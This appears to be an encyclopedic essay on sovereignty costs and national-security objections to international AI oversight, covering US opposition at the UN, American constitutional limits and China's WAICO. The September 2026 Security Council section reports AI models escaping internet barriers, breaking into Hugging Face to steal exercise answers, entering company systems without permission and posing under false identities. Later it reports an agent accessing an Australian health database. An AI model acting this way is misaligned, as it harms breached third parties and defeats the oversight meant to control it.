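# Why states resist international oversight of AI: sovereignty costs and national-security objections

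## What states give up when they delegate AI oversight

Under international oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a body answerable to many governments would examine, monitor or restrict frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, instead of leaving that work to each developer's home country. Proposals range from a scientific panel that publishes reports to an inspectorate that enters data centers and counts chips. In 2026 the firms that build frontier models are mostly American and Chinese, so any far-reaching scheme needs the consent of two rival governments. Each would have to show outsiders things that it hides from the other.

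Governments usually object to international oversight of AI in the name of sovereignty or national security. Those terms cover several losses, and a state may care a great deal about one and hardly at all about another. Scholars of international relations use *sovereignty cost* to mean what a state gives up when it accepts an outside body's access or authority. For AI, that cost can usefully be split into three parts. A state *loses decisions* when it can no longer settle a question alone, such as whether a company may train a larger model. It *exposes secrets* when outsiders learn something that the state or its firms wanted to hide. It accepts *intrusion* when foreign officials enter its territory or deal directly with its firms.

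These losses often occur separately. An inspector who walks through a hall of covered machines intrudes but may learn very little, while a power meter that sends readings to a foreign government can reveal a good deal without anyone crossing the border.

### Four meanings of sovereignty

The political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, distinguished four senses in which people use the word sovereignty:

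- *Interdependence sovereignty* is a state's ability to control what crosses its borders: goods, money, people, ideas, disease.
- *Domestic sovereignty* is the authority of a government inside its own country, together with its ability to make that authority effective.
- *Vattelian sovereignty* is the exclusion of outside sources of authority. Krasner had earlier called it Westphalian, and renamed it after Emmerich de Vattel, the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist who helped to introduce the principle.
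- *International legal sovereignty* is recognition by other states as an independent entity that can sign agreements.

A state can have some elements of sovereignty and lack others. During the Cold War, the countries of Eastern Europe had full diplomatic recognition, but the Soviet Union interfered deeply in their domestic institutions.

An AI inspector first affects Vattelian sovereignty, because an outside official with a right to enter a data center exercises authority where the state claims to be the only source of it. If the official can also order a laboratory to stop work, domestic sovereignty suffers too, because the laboratory now has a second regulator that its own government does not control. Inspection can also weaken interdependence sovereignty, which includes control over data crossing the border. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*,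 apply Krasner's four senses of sovereignty to national AI policies, and they place in this category the rules and "sovereign cloud" projects by which governments try to keep data inside their borders. An inspector who takes training records home does what those policies are meant to prevent. Legal sovereignty remains intact, since a state exercises it by signing an inspection treaty. Krasner points out that the members of the European Union exercised it this way when they created a court with authority over themselves.

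Krasner also classified the ways rulers compromise their autonomy, two of which are voluntary. In a *convention*, such as a human rights accord, a government accepts outside scrutiny regardless of what the other signatories do. In a *contract*, it accepts scrutiny only if the others keep their side of the bargain. An inspection agreement between AI rivals would almost certainly be a contract, so each side would need a way to check that the other was complying, and inspectors would provide it.

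Compromises of this kind are common in history. Krasner's examples include the bondholders' committees that regulated finances in some Balkan states in the nineteenth century, and the conditions that the International Monetary Fund attaches to its loans. States have therefore not always kept the rule that inspection would breach. But most of these examples concern weak, indebted or defeated countries, so they are poor evidence of what the two strongest states in AI would accept.

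### Why some commitments cost more than others

Most later writers on sovereignty costs draw on a 2000 article by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal about "hard" and "soft" international law. The costs it describes range from "simple differences in outcome on particular issues", through a loss of authority over a whole issue area, to "more fundamental encroachments on state sovereignty" (quoted in Oona Hathaway, *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, 2008). Where an agreement falls in that range depends largely on three properties. *Obligation* is the degree to which a commitment is legally binding. *Precision* is how exactly the text specifies the required conduct. *Delegation*, in this scheme, is how far the parties let someone else interpret the rules, apply them and settle disputes. Hard law is high on all three, while soft law relaxes at least one, which makes it easier to agree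 on and lets governments adjust when nobody can foresee how a problem will develop.

Suppose a group of states pledge to develop AI responsibly. They give up almost nothing by doing so. If they make the pledge binding, a government that later abandons it breaks the law as well as its promise. If they then replace "responsibly" with a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a model, a government can no longer defend a training run above the ceiling by arguing that it was responsible. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) takes this sort of agreement as a starting point. If the states then set up a body to determine whether a given run exceeded the ceiling, each government also loses the final say on whether it has complied.

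On Abbott and Snidal's scale, a consultative forum counts as low delegation, a body that monitors and gathers information as moderate, and a strong court or independent administrator as high. An AI inspectorate without power to punish would therefore count as moderate. That rating seems too low to reflect what defense ministries fear, because the scale measures who makes decisions, and inspectors with no decision-making power may still see inside a military data center.

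Bradley and Kelley (2008) observe in *The Concept of International Delegation* that a precise mandate also generally grants less power, because it leaves the international body less to interpret. The UN Security Council owes some of its power to the vagueness of the phrase "threat to the peace", which it may apply as it sees fit. Inspectors would have far more discretion if told to judge whether an AI model endangers the public than if told to count the AI chips in a named building. The International Criminal Court is one exception, since it is a substantial delegation despite its fairly precise mandate, partly because of its subject. Still, a government worried about AI inspectors has good reason to want their task defined narrowly.

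### What states can hand over

Bradley and Kelley define an international delegation as a grant of authority by two or more states to a body above them to decide or act on some matter. The body's output need not be binding, so a committee that only issues opinions still holds delegated authority. A summit of heads of government involves little or no delegation, because the leaders have granted the group no authority in advance. Bradley and Kelley list eight types of authority, and the table gives one of their examples for each, with a possible counterpart in AI.

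| Type of authority | Existing example | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative | The UN Security Council issues binding resolutions on peace and security | A council sets a ceiling on training that binds members without ratification |
| Adjudicative | The International Court of Justice rules on disputes between states | A tribunal decides whether a state broke the ceiling |
| Regulatory | World Trade Organization members adopt binding interpretations of trade agreements by a three-fourths vote | A committee updates the definition of a frontier model |
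| Monitoring and enforcement | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons conducts on-site inspections | Inspectors visit data centers or read remote meters |
| Agenda-setting | The European Commission alone proposes European Union legislation | A body obliges national parliaments to consider its draft AI rules |
| Research and advice | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses published research | A panel reports on what AI systems can do |
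| Policy implementation | The World Bank spends money on agreed programs | A fund pays for computing in poorer countries |
| Redelegation | The European Commission relies on a private board for accounting standards | An agency hires a private laboratory to test models |

States delegate oversight because a specialist body builds expertise that no single government has, and because outside monitoring makes a promise believable when everyone knows the signatories have reasons to cheat.

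How much control a state gives up depends on the type of authority it delegates. In Bradley and Kelley's account, states lose the most control through binding legislation that needs no ratification and court rulings that take effect directly in national law. Monitoring can also reduce their autonomy, especially when it involves physical entry. Even delegating pure research reduces it to some degree, because researchers gain a platform from which to press governments. The loss also depends on the subject, and it is among the greatest in security because the survival of the state is at stake.

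States also give up different amounts under the same treaty. Bradley and Kelley note that the Dominican Republic and Iran may accept identical limits on nuclear weapons from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the Dominican Republic has neither the means nor the wish to build such weapons, so only Iran gives up a real option. Likewise, the few states that could exceed a ceiling on frontier AI training would give up the most by accepting it.

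Besides lost autonomy, Bradley and Kelley list having to compromise on policy, facing penalties and damage to reputation after a breach, and committing money and staff that a state could have used elsewhere. They do not list the loss of secrecy separately. That omission does no harm for much international cooperation, but with AI, secrecy may be the most important thing a state gives up, because a rival could copy the most valuable asset within hours.

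### Consent, exit and drift

Hathaway argues that critics of international bodies exaggerate the loss of sovereignty. A state delegates authority only by consent and can nearly always take it back, as a member of the World Trade Organization can by leaving. On this view, joining an international body is an exercise of sovereignty. Hathaway accepts that some tension remains when the officials who ratify a treaty are not those who make ordinary law, when a country's preferences change, when the body reaches beyond its original mandate, or when a stronger state has pushed a weaker one into consenting.

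The ability to withdraw is a good answer to the fear of losing control over decisions. It also addresses the worry about intrusion, because a state that withdraws can send the inspectors home. It does much less to protect secrets, because withdrawing cannot retrieve a copied file or make an engineer forget how a competitor arranged its training. So a state that doubts the inspectors' discretion has to settle that doubt before they arrive.

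Hathaway's worry about a body that outgrows its mandate is an example of what economists and political scientists call the *principal-agent problem*. A principal (here the member states) appoints an agent (the international body) to act on its behalf. The agent has its own interests and professional habits, and it knows more about its daily work than the principal does, so it can drift from what the principal wanted without the principal noticing. In *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues record the view of taxpayers in donor countries that UN officials spend first and budget afterwards, as well as the opposite charge that states refused peacekeepers the authority to act in Bosnia and Rwanda.

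Delegating authority to an international body can constrain a state more than it first seemed it would, as happened to the United States with the International Court of Justice. Bradley and Kelley recount that in the late 1960s the United States let the court hear disputes under a convention on consular relations, which dealt mostly with matters such as the immunity of consuls. One clause gave foreigners a right to certain notices on arrest. From the late 1990s the court applied that clause to foreign nationals in American death-penalty cases, and in 2005 the United States withdrew from the agreement that gave the court jurisdiction. The clause had been in the original text, so the United States may have misjudged what it was signing. A government asked to sign an AI agreement has reason to worry about making the same mistake, since AI changes faster than consular practice and a clause that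 looks harmless at signature could soon cover a central military program.

Finke illustrates drift in AI oversight with a hypothetical agreement that limits training until a council of experts finds the danger low enough. The council might worry most about systems that escape human control while a member state worries about unemployment, or it might be more cautious than the governments that appointed it. Finke expects states to see this possibility as a limit on their sovereignty and to be less willing to join.

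Member states can keep an international body in check through a narrow mandate, regular reports, voting rules, control of the budget and an easy exit. Finke recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice. That is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far, so signatories could respond if an outsider began to catch up. But rivals have little reason to believe the findings of a body that one of them can defund or pack with friendly staff. Iran and the United States faced this problem when they set up a tribunal for claims between them, and they set money aside in advance so that it could work as independently as possible. Two hostile governments can evidently agree to limit their own control, at least over financial claims.

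### What an AI inspector would want to see

A frontier model consists mainly of *model weights*, the large set of numbers that computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Inspectors might want access to the weights to test for dangerous abilities or to confirm that the model in use is the one they examined. The main risk of granting this access is that secrets will be exposed, since a leak would give a competitor or an enemy the product of the entire training effort.

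*Training data* is the text, code, images and other material from which a model learns. Inspectors could check it for, say, detailed work on dangerous viruses, but it may also contain trade secrets, personal records or, in a military system, intelligence.

Data centers house the specialized chips on which developers train and run AI models, so an agreement that caps computing power has to be checked there or through instruments connected to them. Inspections are intrusive and can reveal how much computing power a state has set aside for its armed forces. Some proposals go beyond observation. Finke mentions schemes in which signatories would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding them. A state might join such a scheme without revealing anything and still give up one of its largest decisions, whether to continue developing AI.

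### The bodies that exist

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly approved the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in a single resolution. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the panel as having a research-and-advice role similar to that of the climate panel, and the dialogue as an annual forum for governments and other participants that excludes military uses of AI. An international network of national AI institutes lets government specialists compare methods for testing models, but it has no authority over its members. The World AI Cooperation Organization is China's initiative for an intergovernmental body on AI. The usual model for anything stronger is the IAEA, whose inspectors check that states do not divert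 civilian nuclear material to weapons. Finke cites it as a case of states voluntarily accepting outside control, which was unprecedented at the time.

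## The United States position: no control of AI by international bodies

No American government has offered to place the country's AI laboratories under an inspectorate like the IAEA's. Since President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the United States has also opposed UN bodies that can do little more than study and discuss AI. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. The speech appears in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a machine transcript of the meeting.

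### From sponsor to opponent

In March 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency, the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, drafted by American diplomats. Sierra Leone's foreign minister later told the Security Council that 120 states had co-sponsored it and all 193 members had joined the consensus. The resolution called on states to keep the design, testing and use of AI systems consistent with the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It set up no institution and created no enforceable duties, so it was entirely soft law on Abbott and Snidal's scale.

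The Biden administration also took AI to the Security Council. When the United States held the Council's rotating presidency in December 2024, it scheduled a ministerial briefing on AI, with Secretary of State Antony Blinken due to chair. The United Nations listed the briefing as a signature event of that presidency.

The Trump administration did not break with this immediately. In August 2025 it let the resolution creating the UN's scientific panel and annual dialogue on AI pass by consensus. It could easily have dissented. At the same sitting, the American delegate demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and then cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

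In October 2025 the American delegation repeated the message of the Kratsios speech to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. In the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the delegation called efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies "counterproductive" and said that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty". It also called compliance with existing arms control agreements essential and asked members to hold violators to account. It therefore opposed new international authority over AI but still wanted other states to keep the weapons treaties they had signed.

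In February 2026, the United States asked for a vote on the appointment of the scientific panel's 40 members, a kind of list the General Assembly usually approves without one. It lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did Russia and China. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The delegate said the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

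The panel can only advise, so that complaint does not literally apply to it. The complaint makes better sense as a worry about what the panel could lead to. Bradley and Kelley note that advisers can still put pressure on governments, and a state that opposes the likely outcome may reasonably object to the first step.

Later that month in New Delhi, Kratsios repeated the rejection of global AI governance at the fourth in a series of international AI summits that Britain began in 2023.

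### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

As president of the Council in September 2026, France called a ministerial meeting on AI and international security for the 23rd. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, gave the reasons in Le Grand Continent's *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). In July, models that the American company OpenAI was testing had escaped the barriers meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the exercise they had been set. In other incidents, several versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot thought it naive to think governments had heard of every such case.

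France also had to show that the subject belonged in the Security Council, whose mandate is peace and security. It argued that AI spreads expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry that can be used for both peaceful and harmful purposes, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The Council had discussed AI before, but never in a meeting devoted to the dangers of increasingly capable systems, including possible loss of human control.

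The Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. All four asked for more international governance than the American government was willing to accept. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei's proposals included evaluation and verification systems that states could use to check whether others were keeping their commitments. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do.

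Trump had publicly given the American answer the day before, when he told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He compared the warnings of AI safety advocates to warnings about climate change and dismissed both, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

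In the same speech, Trump announced that American government documents would call AI "super intelligence". *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports this change alongside a promise to encourage the technology instead of reining it in. Researchers generally reserve the term for machines that far exceed human abilities, but in American official usage since September 2026 it means any AI, including narrow systems such as those that sort mail.

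At the Council, Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios also argued that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause or to build new global structures, and that countries should write their own rules, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. The United States was less alone on this last point than the February vote suggests. Russia's delegate also told the Council that states should decide controls on AI nationally, according to 尚 and 谭's report for the Chinese state news agency, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

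Barrot's account gives some support to the warning about drift. Five weeks after the meeting, the French minister described it as the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI that would take time but was irreversible. A government that never wants international regulation has reason to resist the first steps, even when nobody has yet proposed anything binding.

### The argument at its strongest

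Kratsios told the Council in 2025 that broad over-regulation stifles innovation, encourages centralization, and raises the danger of AI serving "tyranny and conquest". The economic argument is that a global regulator has to win agreement from many governments before it changes a rule, while the technology can change within months. A bad global rule also harms every country at once, and its effects are harder to recognize than those of a bad national rule, which can be compared with results in neighboring countries. The political argument is that whoever controls the only body that can license advanced AI has power over everyone who needs it.

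Kratsios gave the Council no estimate of how much any proposal would slow innovation, and the effect surely varies a great deal. A body that can halt training runs might slow a laboratory badly, while one that collects accident reports would barely slow it. Learning from national mistakes also works best when their effects stay within the country and its government can repair them, but the July break-in at Hugging Face extended beyond OpenAI's own systems.

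The democratic argument seems to me stronger, or at any rate harder to answer with better institutional design. 

American voters can replace the Congress that writes American AI law, but they could not remove the members of an international council that drifted from their wishes, as the council in Finke's hypothetical does. Kratsios described the alternative to international control in terms of "the freedom and duty of citizens" and the "independence and sovereignty of nations".

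AI built under one country's law affects people who vote in another. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government health statistics database, as the Center on International Cooperation noted. Australians had no vote on the rules under which OpenAI built the agent. Altman appealed to democracy to reach the opposite conclusion from Kratsios. In remarks carried in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments accountable to their people would have to cooperate to make them.

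The remaining argument concerns rivalry with other countries. A limit on training constrains the leader more than its rivals, because the leader has to stop while they may keep improving until they reach the same level. If a rival then cheats, the leader may not regain its advantage. The administration also fears that competitors will write the rules. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, it complained that Chinese companies had influenced international efforts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Supporters at home heard the same theme in the 2025 speech, which the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* interpreted to mean that the UN would not dictate American policy and that the United States would lead the world in AI "in perpetuity".

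However, rivals cannot simply impose limits on the United States. General Assembly resolutions on AI do not bind it, a treaty binds it only if it joins, and it can veto any binding decision of the Security Council. The main risk is that the United States joins a body on acceptable terms and the body later changes them. This risk is a stronger reason to refuse open-ended authority than to refuse a treaty that sets fixed limits and cannot be changed without American consent.

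### What Washington offers instead

Kratsios described an export program to sell foreign buyers "full-stack" packages of the chips, models and applications needed to run AI. He said allies and trading partners could build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American technology, and American AI would become the "global gold standard". Under this plan, the United States would influence how other countries use AI through what it sells them, without any country having to delegate authority to an international body.

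The administration also accepts cooperation with governments it chooses. In the Action Plan, it endorsed "likeminded nations working together" to develop AI in line with shared values. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said in June 2026 that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, but said the administration had not yet decided how far to go, according to Nextgov. The administration prefers to deal with China through direct talks, which produced a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026.

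At home the administration relies largely on voluntary commitments. That June, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the federal government examine models for security risks before release. On September 29, six days after the Council meeting, AI companies made a set of commitments with the president called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

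The auditors do part of what advocates of international oversight want, since they are outsiders who examine how a company manages danger. The company exposes some of its secrets to them, but the auditors are domestic, so the United States gives up no decisions and admits no foreign officials. The Accord can therefore do little to reassure another government. If Chinese laboratories promised Beijing that they would hire their own auditors, Washington would hardly treat the auditors' approval as proof that China was keeping an agreement.

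### Constitutional limits that outlast an administration

A future president who reversed all these policies would still face obstacles in American law. The Constitution lets the president make a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree, so 34 senators can defeat one when all 100 vote. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which relies on international monitoring and inspection. Only 48 senators voted for it and 51 voted against, which left it far short of two thirds.

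Besides treaties, presidents can make international agreements that Congress approves by ordinary majorities in both houses, and they can conclude some agreements alone. But a 1961 statute bars the president from committing the country to limit its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or authorization from Congress. It is unsettled whether a ceiling on AI training would count as such a limit. If a president acted alone to avoid the question, the next president could easily drop the promise made to other governments.

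Many AI proposals would also let an international body update the rules, a power American courts have been wary of. The leading case, *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty the United States had ratified, phases the chemical out but lets its members agree on exemptions for critical uses. After ratification, the members issued decisions on the exempt amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency, arguing that the agency's rule allowed more production and use than those decisions permitted.

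The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the agency. It held that the members' decisions were political commitments that governments could press through diplomacy, not law that American judges could enforce. The court reasoned that treating them as law would raise serious doubts about whether Congress may give lawmaking power to an international body. It read the treaty and the statute in a way that avoided that question, and the Supreme Court has not answered it either.

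A treaty might cap the computing power used in training and let a technical committee lower the cap every year. After *NRDC v. EPA*, an American laboratory could plausibly argue that a new cap does not bind it until Congress or a federal agency adopts it. In the meantime, the United States might violate the treaty, and no domestic court would stop the laboratory. Drafters can avoid this problem by fixing the limits in the treaty or by having Congress enact each update. Both methods are slow, and delay matters more for AI than for the pesticide at issue in that case.

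Inspection raises a separate problem because private companies own most of the data centers that inspectors would visit. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, including those of business premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that federal safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a plumbing and electrical firm whose owner had refused them entry. They could obtain one without suspecting an offense if they showed that they had picked the firm under a neutral general plan. The Court exempts a few industries with a long history of close regulation from the warrant requirement. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four, which include firearms dealing and mining but not AI.

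A treaty cannot override the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded that no agreement with a foreign nation frees the government from the Constitution's limits. Congress therefore provided for warrants in the 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, for use when an owner refuses inspectors entry. The same approach could work for data centers, though the United States could not guarantee immediate entry to every private site, since a judge might delay or deny a warrant. Companies could also consent in advance, perhaps as a condition of government contracts. The government can admit inspectors to its own data centers without a warrant, but there the objection is secrecy.

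These rules make some forms of oversight slow or uncertain for the United States, but they do not prevent it from joining an inspection regime. It already belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires members to accept inspections.

### Rejecting global rules while negotiating with Beijing

Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Trump made this denunciation days before a meeting with Chinese president Xi Jinping in New York. The two met again in Shenzhen in November, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). They nonetheless reached an understanding on human control of military decisions. Critics can fairly ask why a government that regards UN experts as a threat to its sovereignty will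 discuss the same technology with its chief rival.

The administration's defenders can reply that a bilateral deal delegates no authority. Each president decides what to discuss, each can walk away, and no permanent staff acquires a mandate that might grow. In Krasner's terms it is a contract, which the United States keeps only while China does. Bilateral talks also include the country whose restraint matters most to American security, without giving a vote to countries that build no frontier models. On this reading, Kratsios objects to global governance but not to diplomacy, which the 2025 speech praised as "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen".

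The reply answers the charge as long as the deals stay small. A channel for reporting incidents does not slow any laboratory or let a rival set limits on the United States. A bilateral cap on training would do both, so two of Washington's three arguments against global rules would apply to its own agreement. Compliance with the cap would also have to be verified. Without an international inspectorate, Chinese officials might well do this inside American data centers. The United States would then be avoiding international authority by exposing its secrets to the government from which it most wants to hide them.

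## China's position: UN-centered governance with equal sovereignty

China endorses global governance of AI, which the United States rejects. Chinese diplomats call the United Nations the main channel for that governance, and in February 2026 China voted for the scientific panel that the United States opposed. Since 2023 the Chinese government has published an initiative, an action plan and a position paper on AI governance, and in July 2026 it founded an intergovernmental organization for AI in Shanghai. China has not offered foreign inspectors access to its laboratories or data centers.

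### The case in Beijing's own terms

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and later Chinese texts build on it. In the version it submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, China (2025) asks governments to give development and security equal weight and to reach consensus through dialogue. It holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and that anyone who supplies AI abroad should respect the sovereignty and laws of the receiving country. China also supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, which is more than the Trump administration would accept.

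Beijing prefers the UN partly because it includes developing countries that are missing from other bodies working on AI governance. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, adopted AI principles in 2019, and the G7 drew up a code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023. A November 2026 commentary in China's Economic Daily argued that governance lags behind the technology and is badly fragmented, and that developing countries have far too little say in it. In the UN General Assembly, Zambia has the same vote as the United States. China used the Assembly in July 2024, a few months after the first American resolution on AI, to win adoption by consensus of its own draft on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure.

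The Chinese texts are mostly about development. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as a potential "international public good", and only one of its thirteen points deals mainly with safety. Most of the others concern spreading the technology through computing infrastructure, data, common standards and training. In July 2026, Xi promised that over the next five years China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries and install its Mazu weather-warning system in 30 of them, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

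China also objects when governments cite safety or security as a reason to withhold technology. It did so in a position paper for a UN forum on cybersecurity in July 2026, which Tao and Sun (2026) summarized for the state-run Global Times in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*. Under the paper's principles, every country may choose its own AI path and suppliers, nobody should force it to take sides, and no country should pursue technological monopolies or "exclusive arrangements". These principles are clearly aimed at American export controls on advanced chips. Pakistan, a close partner of China, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

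Events in 2026 made this complaint more persuasive. On June 12 the American administration moved to block non-US residents from Mythos and Fable, then Anthropic's most advanced models, on national-security grounds. The company abruptly suspended access worldwide, according to a Reuters report cited by Tao and Sun. Foreign users who had built on those models lost them through a decision their own governments had no part in. That is awkward for Washington, which has offered to let allies build "sovereign" AI on American technology. A month later, when Hugging Face tried to defend itself against OpenAI's escaped models, the safeguards in closed American models blocked its team. According to Roytburg, the team fought off the attack with an open Chinese model instead.

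China's principle is hard to apply. In the 2023 initiative, China seeks to keep AI from terrorists and organized criminals, so it accepts that some users should be denied access. But the initiative offers no test for distinguishing such a restriction from one meant to hold back a competitor. American officials defend the chip controls as a way to keep the technology from China's armed forces, and China restricts its own exports and data when it believes its security is at stake.

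### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed two weeks later (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members.

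*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists WAICO's first 37 members. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any European Union country. China is therefore the only leading AI state in the organization, so any power to inspect frontier laboratories would apply almost entirely to China.

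China became the first country to ratify the agreement when the Standing Committee of its legislature approved ratification on November 6. The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law who examined the agreement article by article, describes a simple structure with a decision-making Council and a Secretariat, both based in Shanghai. Members pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, as long as this does not distort the organization's purposes.

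The Council decides by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, a decision can pass with two thirds of the members present and voting, provided two thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could then be enough. The other members could outvote China, at least in principle. China has therefore accepted the arrangement that worries Washington, a body whose majority can decide against it, but this organization has few powers that could harm China.

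The six functions in the agreement, as Magliveras lists them, are these:

- matching supply and demand for AI among members
- building up members' AI capacity
- aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- cooperating on research and open-source software
- promoting global governance in step with the UN process
- working with other international organizations

None of them includes inspection, licensing or a duty to report on the models a member's companies train. The agreement also limits WAICO to civilian AI. China's state news agency reassured prospective members in July that joining would place no unnecessary restrictions on their AI development. In Bradley and Kelley's terms, WAICO both advises and implements policy, and a member gives up very little by joining.

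The organization's role could grow, since one of its stated purposes is to address AI risks collectively. Its Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it might be able to set up a group to test models. Magliveras thinks it might eventually issue binding principles without a new treaty. Even then, its officials would have no right to enter a data center, because the members have not agreed to admit them. A member that disliked its direction could leave with a year's notice.

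WAICO is independent of the UN, which is in tension with the claim that the UN is the main channel. Beijing replies that the organization exists to support the UN's work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch in Shanghai and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). SESEC leaves open whether members with limited technical capacity will adopt Chinese-led standards. If they do, China will gain the kind of influence that Washington seeks through its export program.

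### What China has agreed to let outsiders check

Beijing often calls for the testing of AI systems, but it has left open who would do the testing.

| Chinese text | Provisions on testing and control | Left unspecified or excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Testing according to level of risk; AI that people can review, monitor and trace; constant human control | Who tests, and whether foreigners may |
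| Action Plan, 2025 | Risk testing, shared information on threats, emergency response | Any duty to open a laboratory or data center |
| Position paper, July 2026, as Tao and Sun report it | A global standard and system for grading the cybersecurity risk of large models | Who runs the system and what access they get |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | Coordination of rules and technical standards for civilian AI | Inspection, and all military AI |

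None of these provisions allows foreign access to model weights, data centers or military systems. In the 2023 initiative, China only asks governments, especially those of major powers, to be prudent and responsible with military AI.

The global testing system in the July 2026 position paper comes closest to outside oversight. In its mildest form, each government would test its own companies' models against a shared standard and publish the grades, and China would give up almost nothing. In a stronger form, an international laboratory would test the models, and it would need at least an ordinary user's access and, for some tests, the models' weights.

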